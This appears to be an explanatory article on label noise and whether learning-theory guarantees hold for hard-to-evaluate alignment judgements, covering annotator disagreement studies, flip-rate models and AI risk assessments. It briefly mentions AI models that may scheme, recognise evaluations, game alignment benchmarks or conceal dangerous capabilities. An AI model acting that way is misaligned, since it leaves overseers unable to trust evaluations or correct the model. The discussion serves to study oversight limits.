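# Do hard-to-evaluate alignment tasks meet the noise conditions that learning guarantees need?

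## Noisy labels and hard-to-evaluate alignment tasks

In machine learning, a label is the answer someone attaches to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "true" for a statement. Labels are noisy when some of them are wrong. Learning theorists have proved that a program can often still find the right rule from noisy labels, as long as the errors stay within certain limits.

AI developers rely heavily on people to rate a chatbot's answers, compare pairs of answers, or read through evidence about whether a system is safe, and they use these judgements to train or test the system. Whether the theorems about noisy labels apply to these judgements depends on how people make mistakes. Occasional mistakes by different judges on different items mostly cancel out with enough labels, but more labels only reinforce a mistake that most judges share. The question matters most in AI alignment, the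 effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, because much of what alignment researchers have to judge is hard to check.

### The basic terms

An item x is whatever the judge evaluates, such as a statement, a pair of replies or a file of evidence. In the simplest case, the label is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The labelling pool is the whole group the judges come from. The label probability η(x) is the chance that a judge drawn at random from the pool gives x the label 1. If 80% of the pool would answer yes, η(x) is 0.8.

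The majority answer is the label that more than half of the pool would give. It is also the best prediction of the next judge's answer, and the Bayes classifier is the rule that always predicts it. The label margin is |η(x) − 1/2|, which ranges from 0 for an evenly split pool to 0.5 for a unanimous one. The target is the answer the learner is meant to reproduce, and it may differ from the majority answer.

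Suppose a company asks a large pool of people to mark statements as true (1) or false (0). All three statements below are true, and the label probabilities are invented.

| Statement | η(x) | Label margin | Majority answer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pacific is larger than the Atlantic | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria has more people than Russia | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

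The judges are mostly guessing about Nigeria, so more labels help. A majority vote of three judges is right about 57% of the time, a vote of 101 about 84%, and a vote of 1,001 more than 99.9%. On Reno, most judges make the same mistake. They reason, sensibly enough, that Nevada lies east of California, but forget how far east the coast bends. More labels therefore make the result worse. A majority vote of three judges is wrong about 90% of the time, and a vote of 101 is practically always wrong. Shared error like this makes a learner converge on the wrong answer, while ambiguity like that in the Nigeria question makes learning slower.

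The error rate of a classifier (any rule that assigns labels to items) is how often it disagrees with a fresh label from the pool. If the three statements come up equally often, a classifier that always gives the pool's majority answer errs 5%, 45% and 20% of the time on them, or 23.3% on average, and no classifier can do better. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus this minimum. Marking all three statements true gives an error rate of 43.3%, so the excess risk is 20 percentage points, all of it from Reno. Yet all three statements are true, so this is the only classifier that labels them all correctly. A guarantee of low excess risk therefore concerns agreement with the pool, and it applies to the truth only where the pool's majority is right.

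All of these quantities belong to an item and a pool together. Ask geographers about Reno and η(x) might be 0.9.

### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some tasks are much more exposed to the Reno problem than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws two distinctions that help to sort them. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents step by step. At each step, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that these assessments could be compelling and badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

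They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as identifying objects in images or deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

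Those two fuzzy tasks are not equally troublesome, so a further distinction is needed. Hardly anyone can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet people easily recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues count this as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. They also include ordinary writing, since people can give a reliable training signal on it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed.

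Fuzziness concerns whether anyone can state the criteria. It does not determine the label margin, which for the bus is close to its maximum. Difficulty of supervision concerns the gap between the majority answer and the target, which can exist at any label margin, even a large one. So high agreement among judges does not prove that a task is easy to supervise.

The paper's main example of a hard-to-supervise task is inferring alignment from proxies. Researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they instead run honesty tests, probe the system's internal workings, and experiment on model organisms (models studied as stand-ins for a misaligned one). Someone then has to judge how much we can infer from the results about the system in real use. Combining many such results into one verdict is also hard to supervise, because results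 that share an assumption can all be wrong if that assumption is false.

How good is the evidence that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed? Bowkis and colleagues argue largely from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, despite the lack of supporting evidence, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because hypotheses there are easy to test. Psychology, where they are harder to test, has corrected itself less well, and in alignment a wrong "safe" verdict could put a misaligned system into use before anyone notices the mistake. (The paper adds several reasons why errors in AI-written research may be especially hard for reviewers to spot.)

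This argument by analogy is reasonable, but nobody knows how often alignment researchers misjudge what a proxy shows, because counting their mistakes would require the correct answers, which are missing. One of the workarounds Bowkis and colleagues suggest is to study tasks that a domain expert finds easy to judge and a non-expert does not, so that the expert can supply the correct answers. Until someone does that for a given task, "hard to supervise" is best treated as a hypothesis about the task and the pool of judges.

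### Three test cases

Three tasks, A, B and C, cover most of the range.

In **task A**, the judge sees a line of a mathematical argument and the lines before it, and answers yes or no to whether the step holds. The task is crisp and its target is a fact, but judges still make mistakes, including shared ones. For example, many readers will accept a step that divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero. Bowkis and colleagues also list compelling but false proofs among the errors of current models. Task A differs from the other tasks because people can settle a dispute by spelling the step out in full or by putting it through a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line.

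**Task B: which of two chatbot replies is better?** Suppose a user wants help with a resignation letter, and one reply is brief and correct while the other is longer and warmer. Judges will split, and neither side is necessarily wrong. But if a user asks about a drug dose and the more fluent reply gives the wrong number, judges who don't know the right dose may well prefer that reply, and their errors will tend to go in the same direction. Much of Task B resembles the writing that Bowkis and colleagues call easy to supervise, and some of it resembles Reno.

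**Task C is to judge whether a body of evidence shows that the risk from a model's misalignment is low.** Misalignment here means that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One such body of evidence is the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in August 2026. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

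Anthropic's case consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the particular training that these models went through, and the company's alignment assessment. Each of these supports alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing a stronger conclusion from all four is reasonable if they can fail separately, but less reasonable if one flaw affects several of them. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

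In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

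The two verdicts on whether the risk is low have the same label, 1, but the reasons behind them affect whether they apply to the next model. If that model is far more capable but has the same safeguards and the same kind of training, a verdict based on limited capabilities no longer stands, while one based on the safeguards and training may. A learner that receives only the label 1 cannot tell which reason was behind it, so it has no basis for treating the next model differently.

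The answer also depends on how the question is worded. "Is the risk low?" and "does this evidence show that the risk is low?" can have different answers, and the October review comes close to a yes on the first and a no on the second. METR's reviewers have made this distinction before. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, they concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this different risk was very low. That finding is about Anthropic's argument and leaves open how large the risk is.

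Nobody had an answer key for task C either. No proof checker exists for it, and a year without catastrophe would not tell us whether the risk was one in ten or one in a thousand, since that is the most likely outcome in both cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. She also finds the companies' safety claims too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. If so, there is a problem even before labelling, because the item being labelled has no definite target.

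Better access to evidence does not always lead judges to agree, though it surely helps with some questions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of confidential material. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. The assessment was about the speed of AI research, not misalignment, but there is little reason to expect misalignment to be easier to assess.

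### What a guarantee may require

Theorems about noisy labels make different assumptions, but four are common, and a task may meet only some of them.

*The majority answer matches the target.* With enough labels, a good learner approaches the majority answer, even if that answer is wrong. On task A, someone can settle a sample of the steps beyond dispute and count how often the majority was wrong. On task B, the majority answer is correct by definition if "better" means "what this pool prefers". If it means "more accurate", the majority can be wrong, as the drug dose example shows. On task C, nobody can directly compare the majority answer with the target.

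*The label margin is not too small.* When judges are almost evenly split, as with Nigeria, a learner needs many labels to find out which side is ahead. Some theorems require a minimum label margin on every item, while others require only that close items be rare. The resignation letter is a close item, and if most of task B is similar, the number of labels needed may be too large to collect, even though no judge has made an error.

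*The labels are independent.* For a given item, one judge's label should carry no information about another's. This fails when judges confer or can see earlier ratings, and when the "judges" are copies of one model that repeat a single answer. A hundred such labels may be little more informative than one. Independent judges can still share an error. In the Reno example, the judges can answer in separate rooms, which makes their labels fully independent, but four fifths of them will still be wrong. Task C has few independent labels because few people have seen the confidential evidence, and they tend to know one another's work. Cotra, for instance, has worked on a METR investigation, so her doubts and those of the October reviewers should not count as two independent opinions.

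*The learner's class contains a good classifier.* A learner chooses from a limited set of rules, called its class, and if every rule in the set is poor, even perfect labels will not produce a good classifier. For example, a program that uses only the length of a reply cannot learn to spot a wrong drug dose. This requirement applies to training, but not to using labels only to test a finished system. Large neural networks can represent a great many rules, but a richer class does not help when the item being classified lacks the necessary information. If a model that conceals a dangerous capability and a model that lacks it would produce the same file of test results, no rule that uses only the file can tell them apart.

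## Say what a correct label is

A noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong, so you can't state one until you've decided what makes a label correct. The votes alone show only how often labelers disagree, which is not the same as how often they are wrong.

Suppose a company shows 100 of its employees, picked at random, the sentence "As I said in my last email, the deadline was Tuesday" and asks whether it is rude. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. We can't count how many of those labels are wrong until we say what a correct label is.

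The target could be a *fact*, such as whether the sentence offended the colleague who received it, which the company can ask her. If it did, 40% of the labels are wrong, and if it didn't, the 60% majority is wrong.

The target could also be *the judgement of a stated population*, here the company's staff. A vote is then not wrong merely because most colleagues disagree with it. The 60/40 split estimates how opinion divides among the staff, to within about ten percentage points because the company asked only 100 people. If the company needs a single label, it can narrow the target to the answer most staff would give. The 40 no votes then count as noise, and the label margin is only 0.1, even though no one has made a mistake.

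The target could also be *one person's preference*. Suppose the company is building an assistant that warns each employee about emails that employee would find rude. Priya's yes and Tom's no are then both correct, and the noise rate may well be zero. But a classifier whose only input is the sentence must give Priya and Tom the same answer, so it will be wrong for at least 40 of the 100 people even if every label is correct. It also needs the employee's identity as an input, which collecting more votes doesn't provide.

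A definition of a correct label has to specify a population because different groups label differently. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. They also warn that getting representative labels for each item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators (people who supply labels), which few dataset budgets can cover.

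### How much disagreement is error?

A 60/40 vote looks the same under all three targets. Researchers can learn more by asking people why they chose a label and, later, whether they still find that reason convincing.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. They took 500 items from ChaosNLI, an existing collection with 100 labels per item, and had four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, label them afresh. In the first round, each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each item, including their own,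 without names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgements in total. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation for it.

For example, in one item the premise was that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "open", since the premise gives no upper limit. A third answered "false" because the premise mentions cents, and the fourth answered "true". In the second round, the third and fourth annotators each rejected their own explanation, so both labels count as errors. But two of the other three annotators thought the third annotator's explanation for "false" made sense.

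| | Explanations | Distinct labels | Labels per item | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own author | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of three colleagues | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Here α is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A distinct label is one answer to one item, however many annotators gave it.

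Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (14.7%) were errors. (The paper also describes 188 of the 500 items as self-identified errors, but only 129 labels meet the definition, so that figure probably counts items with at least one explanation that its writer rejected.) One label per item would have made 500 labels, so the other 378 reflect disagreement. About two thirds of that surplus remained after annotators reviewed their own work, but only a little over a third remained after their colleagues reviewed it. Whether most of the disagreement was valid therefore depends on who reviews the labels.

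These figures don't apply to ordinary inference data, because ChaosNLI took from this source only items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The method also misses any mistake that the person who made it still believes. Someone who thinks Reno lies east of Los Angeles will write "Nevada is east of California" and approve it a month later.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the 129 errors without a second round. They had several methods rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 if every error comes first and about 15 for a random order. The best method based on how a small model learns the labels during training scored 22.8, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, scored 31.3. In *EVADE* (2025), Zuo, Plank and Peng had four open models write and score their own explanations, and the best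 result was 26.8. All these models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Ranking the labels by the other human annotators' approvals scored only 46.5, so even trained people who had read every explanation could not reliably predict which labels an annotator would take back.

Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had split on other items, with and without the labels that authors had retracted. Removing those labels made the predictions worse. For one model, the divergence from the true split (zero is a perfect match) rose from 0.17 to 0.25. One possible reason is that a label its author retracts may still be the answer that a tenth of the population would give. Another is that removing labels left too many items with a single answer. In either case, limiting the data to labels that their authors stood by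 made it less useful for predicting how annotators split.

### Separating the sources of error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label the way survey researchers treat an answer, as a true value plus an error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, they split the error ε into three parts:

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

β_j is the difficulty of the item, such as an ambiguous sentence or a blurred photograph. ρ_i is a lasting trait of the annotator, such as a lack of medical training. σ_ijt is the context, meaning whatever differs from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. The parts call for different remedies: clearer instructions for the first, better training or selection of annotators for the second and shorter sessions for the third.

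So far the model assumes one true value per item, μ_j. When people may hold different but equally defensible views, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the stable difference in how annotator i reads item j. Only carelessness in reporting a view (ρ or σ) then counts as error, whether the view itself is common or unusual (δ).

They applied the framework to VariErr in three ways. First, they took the correct label for each item to be the one with the most approvals in the second round. By that definition, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). The odds of an error were also nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, which is itself a form of disagreement, so the difference is less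 impressive than it sounds.

Next, they counted a label as correct if the annotator who gave it later judged it correct. This reversed the pattern, so that items hardly mattered (0.05) and annotators mattered a great deal (1.19). Both analyses used the same labels and differed only in how they defined a correct one.

The third analysis looked at who approved whose labels. If there is one truth, approval should vary mainly because some items are hard for everybody, whereas certain pairs should keep approving each other's labels if people hold different truths. The largest source of variance was the judge (1.16), followed by the item (0.94), the pairing of labeller and judge (0.23) and the labeller (0.02).

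Chew and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth. The largest component reflects how strict each judge was. By these estimates, a typical judge approves about 91% of labels on a typical item, and a judge one standard deviation stricter approves about 76%. A judge can be strict out of habit, without holding a different view of the answer. The pairing component comes closest to measuring different views, but it is only a quarter of the size of the item component. Chew and colleagues also point out that two people may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or the same training. All of these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. The evidence on context is weaker still, because the two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label and nobody labelled an item twice.

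### One right answer or several?

Researchers disagree about whether a dataset should have a single correct label per item at all.

People who treat disagreement as signal object first to majority voting. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), majority voting became the default because annotation platforms were built to output one label, and it favours whichever group has the most annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites a finding that using a different jury changed 14% of toxicity classifications. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies, which found disagreement on over 30% of their examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. For some tasks, a shared answer may not be the aim. *Whose Values?* (2025) calibrates its labels to each individual because it studies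 the values that people see expressed in social media posts.

*Position* (2026) goes further and holds that every ground truth results from human decisions and is only one of many that were possible. People do decide what to ask, but a question, once fixed, can still have only one correct answer. Reno's location, for example, doesn't depend on what annotators decide. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) recognizes that some items have several valid answers, and that people also disagree about facts because they misread the guidelines or stop paying attention.

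The main argument for keeping one answer is that a system has to act on one. A platform either removes a post or leaves it up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain that large platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion and write their policies to leave as little room for it as possible. They trained their own moderation model on the same posts with opposite labels under different policies. On this approach, a label is correct for a post under a particular policy. They accepted a policy only if independent readers reached at least 0.9 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that highly subjective categories may never reach that level.

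Even when annotators have written guidelines, someone often has to settle their disagreements. For the moderation benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed on 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 by discussion and left ten to a third annotator, who also settled all 283 disagreements in two later sets. Most of the disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. When the third annotator decided a post's label, the "correct" label may be only that person's opinion.

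An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much agreement depends on the question annotators are asked. They split 60 annotators into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who said whether they personally found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time on average. Those given only a short definition of hate speech agreed about as often (72.5%), while those who applied detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. The annotators with guidelines were answering a different question, about what the guidelines imply, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that answers to the first question became less noisy. It shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, which they could do even if the guidelines were bad.

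A written rule doesn't fully determine the correct label either. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple rules, including a code for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for school meals. Some participants said whether an image showed features that the rule prohibited, such as a large dog, and the researchers inferred from their answers whether it broke the rule. Others read the rule and judged directly whether the image broke it. The first method found more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for dogs and meals, although logically the two should agree. People seem to give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations. Models trained on the factual answers were worse at predicting the direct judgements, and the loss of accuracy was as large as that caused by adding 20% to 40% label noise.

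Those who treat disagreement as signal have the better case about what to store, because a developer can compute the majority from individual labels but can't recover those labels from the majority. Their opponents are right that the system needs one answer when it acts. A developer can keep every label and still state a rule for choosing that answer. The developer then has to defend the rule on its merits, because a high agreement figure doesn't justify it.

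### Targets for tasks A, B and C

The correct label for task A is a matter of fact, because the step either follows from the lines before it or doesn't. The instructions still have to settle some cases, such as a true step that skips half a page of working. One workable rule is that a step holds if someone can fill in the gap and a proof checker accepts the result. Under that rule, a 60/40 vote on a step means at least 40% of the labels are wrong.

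**Task B needs separate labels for accuracy and preference.** Whether a reply gives the right drug dose is a question of fact, but which of two sound resignation letters is better depends on the person sending it. Developers mostly have hired raters, though, so in practice the target is what a population prefers. They should name that population, such as adults who use the product, and check that the raters resemble it. In the checks that follow, the target for task B is which of two factually sound replies such a population prefers, and accuracy is labeled separately.

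**Task C also has a factual target**, although nobody can look it up. For example, whether a model is scheming is a fact about the model. "Low" needs a numerical threshold as well, and someone has to make a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable before labelling starts.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that human approval of an answer to a task like C does not show that the answer is correct. If the target were what most qualified reviewers would conclude, the majority answer would match it by definition, even if that answer were wrong.

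On some questions about values, people disagree about what makes a label correct. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to help a terminally ill parent die, and raters compare two replies. One person thinks the better reply is the one that fits the user's values, another thinks it is the one that fits the views of the country's residents, and a third thinks one reply is right whatever anyone believes. More votes won't settle this, because the three disagree about what the votes are evidence of. For similar reasons, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" as a bottleneck in human supervision,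 separate from biased judgement. A developer can still calculate a noise rate under any one of the three standards, but people who reject that standard have no reason to accept the figure.

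## Check that the noise leaves the right answer learnable

Suppose the target is settled and a developer can collect as many labels as it likes from the same pool. The learner's error against the target may keep shrinking towards zero, as it would on the Nigeria question, or it may stop shrinking at some level above zero, as on Reno. The outcome depends on the flip rate (the chance that a judge's label differs from the target) and how that rate varies between items, and surprisingly little on the overall share of wrong labels.

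The learner here uses a simple method called empirical risk minimization, which picks the classifier in its class that disagrees with the fewest labels.

### Every label is equally likely to be wrong

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced random classification noise. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of searches. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or officials accuse an innocent traveller because somebody else hid contraband in the luggage. In the model, every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, whoever the traveller is, and the mistakes are independent of each other.

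Take any classifier h, and let d be the share of items on which it differs from the target. It can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either h is wrong and the label is right, with probability d(1 − ρ), or h is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − d)ρ. (If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels.) Adding the two gives

P(h ≠ noisy label) = d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · P(h ≠ target)

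If ρ is below one half, then 1 − 2ρ is positive, and a classifier that errs less against the target also disagrees less with the noisy labels. The noise therefore leaves the ranking of classifiers unchanged. With ρ = 0.3, the numbers look like this:

| Classifier | Differs from the target | Disagrees with the noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0% | 30% |
| A good classifier | 5% | 32% |
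| A mediocre one | 20% | 38% |
| A coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 70% |

The correct classifier disagrees with three labels in ten, but every other classifier disagrees with more, so the learner can find the correct one without knowing which labels are wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that the ranking of classifiers stays the same even if the class doesn't contain the target. The learner then finds the best classifier in the class.

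Noise has shrunk the gap between the top two rows from 5 points to 2, and detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. That factor is about 6 at ρ = 0.3 and 100 at ρ = 0.45. By a formula from Diochnos, about 53,000 labels are enough at ρ = 0.3 for a learner with 1,000 candidate classifiers to get below 5% error with 95% confidence, and tighter formulas give lower numbers. At ρ = 0.5 every classifier disagrees with half the labels, so the labels contain no information. Above 0.5 the ranking reverses, and the worst classifier disagrees with the fewest labels.

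The same equation gives an estimate of ρ. The target disagrees with a share ρ of the labels and no classifier disagrees with fewer, so the lowest disagreement the learner can reach is roughly the noise rate. But this works only if the class contains the target and the noise is random. On the Reno question, a classifier that copies the judges' mistake disagrees with 20% of the labels, so the estimate would be 20% even though 80% of the labels are wrong.

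Random classification noise, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong, describes misclicks well but not much else. It also implies that judges split the same way on every item, such as 70/30 at ρ = 0.3, however easy or hard the item is. Real judges rarely do, and the three geography statements already break this rule.

### Judges who are too lenient or too strict

A more realistic model, called class-conditional noise, has two flip rates. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a judge says no when the target is yes, and ρ₀ the chance that a judge says yes when the target is no. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out how to learn from labels with this kind of noise in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

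Suppose, using invented rates, that the judges in task A reject 5% of valid steps but accept 60% of invalid ones, because an invalid step usually looks fine. The probability η(x) that a judge labels a step "valid" is then 0.95 for a valid step and 0.60 for an invalid one. The majority label is "valid" in both cases, so a learner that follows the majority will approve every step, no matter how many labels it has. The labels still distinguish the two kinds of step, however, and a rule that accepts a step only if more than, say, 80% of judges would accept it classifies every step correctly.

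To find the right threshold in general, let t(x) be the probability that the target is 1, given what the learner can see of the item. For a factual question that the item settles completely, t(x) is 0 or 1. The label probability is

η(x) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · t(x)

The best guess about the target changes from no to yes at t(x) = 1/2, where η(x) equals (1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁)/2. This threshold is 0.775 in the example. It is 0.5 when the two flip rates are equal, which is why random noise needs no correction. The flip rates must add up to less than 1, because at exactly 1 judges accept valid and invalid steps equally often and no threshold can separate them.

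Natarajan and colleagues give two ways to build this correction into training. One changes the loss, the penalty for a prediction given a label. The simplest loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If y is the label the judge gave and y′ is the other label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ_y′) · loss(y) − ρ_y · loss(y′)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With the flip rates from task A, this gives some odd-looking penalties:

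| Judge's label | Penalty for predicting "valid" | Penalty for predicting "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| Invalid | 2.71 | −1.71 |

On average, these penalties match the ones the learner would receive if the judge were right. An invalid step gets the label "valid" 60% of the time and "invalid" 40% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.6 × (−0.14) + 0.4 × 2.71 = 1 for predicting "valid" and 0.6 × 1.14 + 0.4 × (−1.71) = 0 for predicting "invalid". Individual penalties are larger and vary more than before, so the learner needs more labels, especially when 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is close to zero.

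The other method weights the two kinds of disagreement differently. In the example, disagreeing with a judge who said "invalid" has a weight of 0.775, and disagreeing with one who said "valid" has a weight of 0.225. A classifier's average weighted disagreement is then a constant plus 0.175 times its error against the target, so the ranking of classifiers is correct, as it was under random noise.

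So more labels can sometimes overcome an error that judges share. Here the majority is wrong about every invalid step, and the learner still recovers the target, but only because it is given the flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues assume in their theorems that these rates are known. In their experiments, they tune the settings by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. But if the same lenient judges label the held-out data, plain accuracy favours the setting that best reproduces their leniency.

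The noisy labels alone don't determine the flip rates either. Suppose judges accept some steps 95% of the time and others 60%. The second group may be invalid steps that look fine, or valid steps that are hard to follow. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, but they imply opposite correct answers for every step in the group.

Somebody therefore has to check a sample. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, assume a large set of noisy labels and a small set that experts have checked. For each checked item they keep the noisy label alongside the correct one, so the share of mismatches in each class estimates its flip rate. A rough estimate may be good enough. If auditors find 100 invalid steps and judges had accepted 60 of them, ρ₀ is 0.6, give or take about 0.1. That error moves the threshold by only 0.05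 either way, which keeps it well inside the gap between 0.60 and 0.95.

### Flip rates that differ from item to item

Two flip rates still can't describe the noise if some invalid steps fool people far more often than others. Under instance-dependent noise, each item x has its own flip rate, ρ(x). If the item determines the target, the majority answer is right exactly when ρ(x) is below one half.

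The average flip rate is then a poor guide to whether the right answer is learnable. If judges are wrong 40% of the time on every item, the majority is still right on each one, and a flexible learner will reach the right answers with enough labels. But if judges are always wrong on the same 5% of items and right on the rest, the learner will end up wrong on that 5%, however many labels it gets.

As a less extreme case, suppose 5% of the steps in task A divide both sides by a quantity that might be zero, and 80% of judges wrongly accept them. On all other steps, judges err 10% of the time.

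| | Other steps (95%) | Division steps (5%) | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| Correct classifier's disagreement with the labels | 10% | 80% | 13.5% |
| Majority classifier's disagreement with the labels | 10% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Majority classifier's error against the target | 0% | 100% | 5% |

A flexible learner converges on the majority classifier, so its error falls towards 5% and stops there. In general, the error floor is about equal to the share of items with flip rates above one half. Testing the classifier on fresh labels from the same pool won't expose the problem. The majority classifier scores 3 points better than the correct one on those labels, so a larger test makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

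The floor is ε only if the learner is flexible enough to treat the division steps differently from all other steps. A learner with fewer rules to choose from can do better or worse. Suppose it has only the correct rule and a cruder one that is wrong on the division steps and on another 2% of steps. The two rules disagree on 7% of steps, where 60% of the labels are wrong, so the learner picks the cruder rule and its error is 7%. If the cruder rule is wrong on another 15% of steps instead of 2%, only 27.5% of the labels where the rules disagree are wrong, and the learner picks the correct rule.

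The "below one half" test can fail when the learner's information leaves the target uncertain. Suppose 70% of the models with a certain pattern of test results are safe, so t(x) = 0.7. Judges who see more of the evidence than the learner call a safe model unsafe 40% of the time and an unsafe one safe 10% of the time. Both flip rates are below one half, but the probability that a judge answers "safe" is η(x) = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The majority answer is therefore "unsafe", although "safe" is the better guess. This can't happen if the two flip rates on an item are equal and below one half.

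The pattern of errors also affects how well methods for cleaning up noisy labels work. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images and table entries in controlled ways and had a group of classifiers label the results. Lowering the contrast of a dog photo, for example, makes the dog look more like a black cat. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets, although they had handled similar amounts of noise from unreliable labellers.

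### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn all of this into a single test. For each item, they compare how far the judges lean towards the right answer with how far they ought to lean. With two labels, the relative signal strength of an item is

(η(x) − 1/2) / (t(x) − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative

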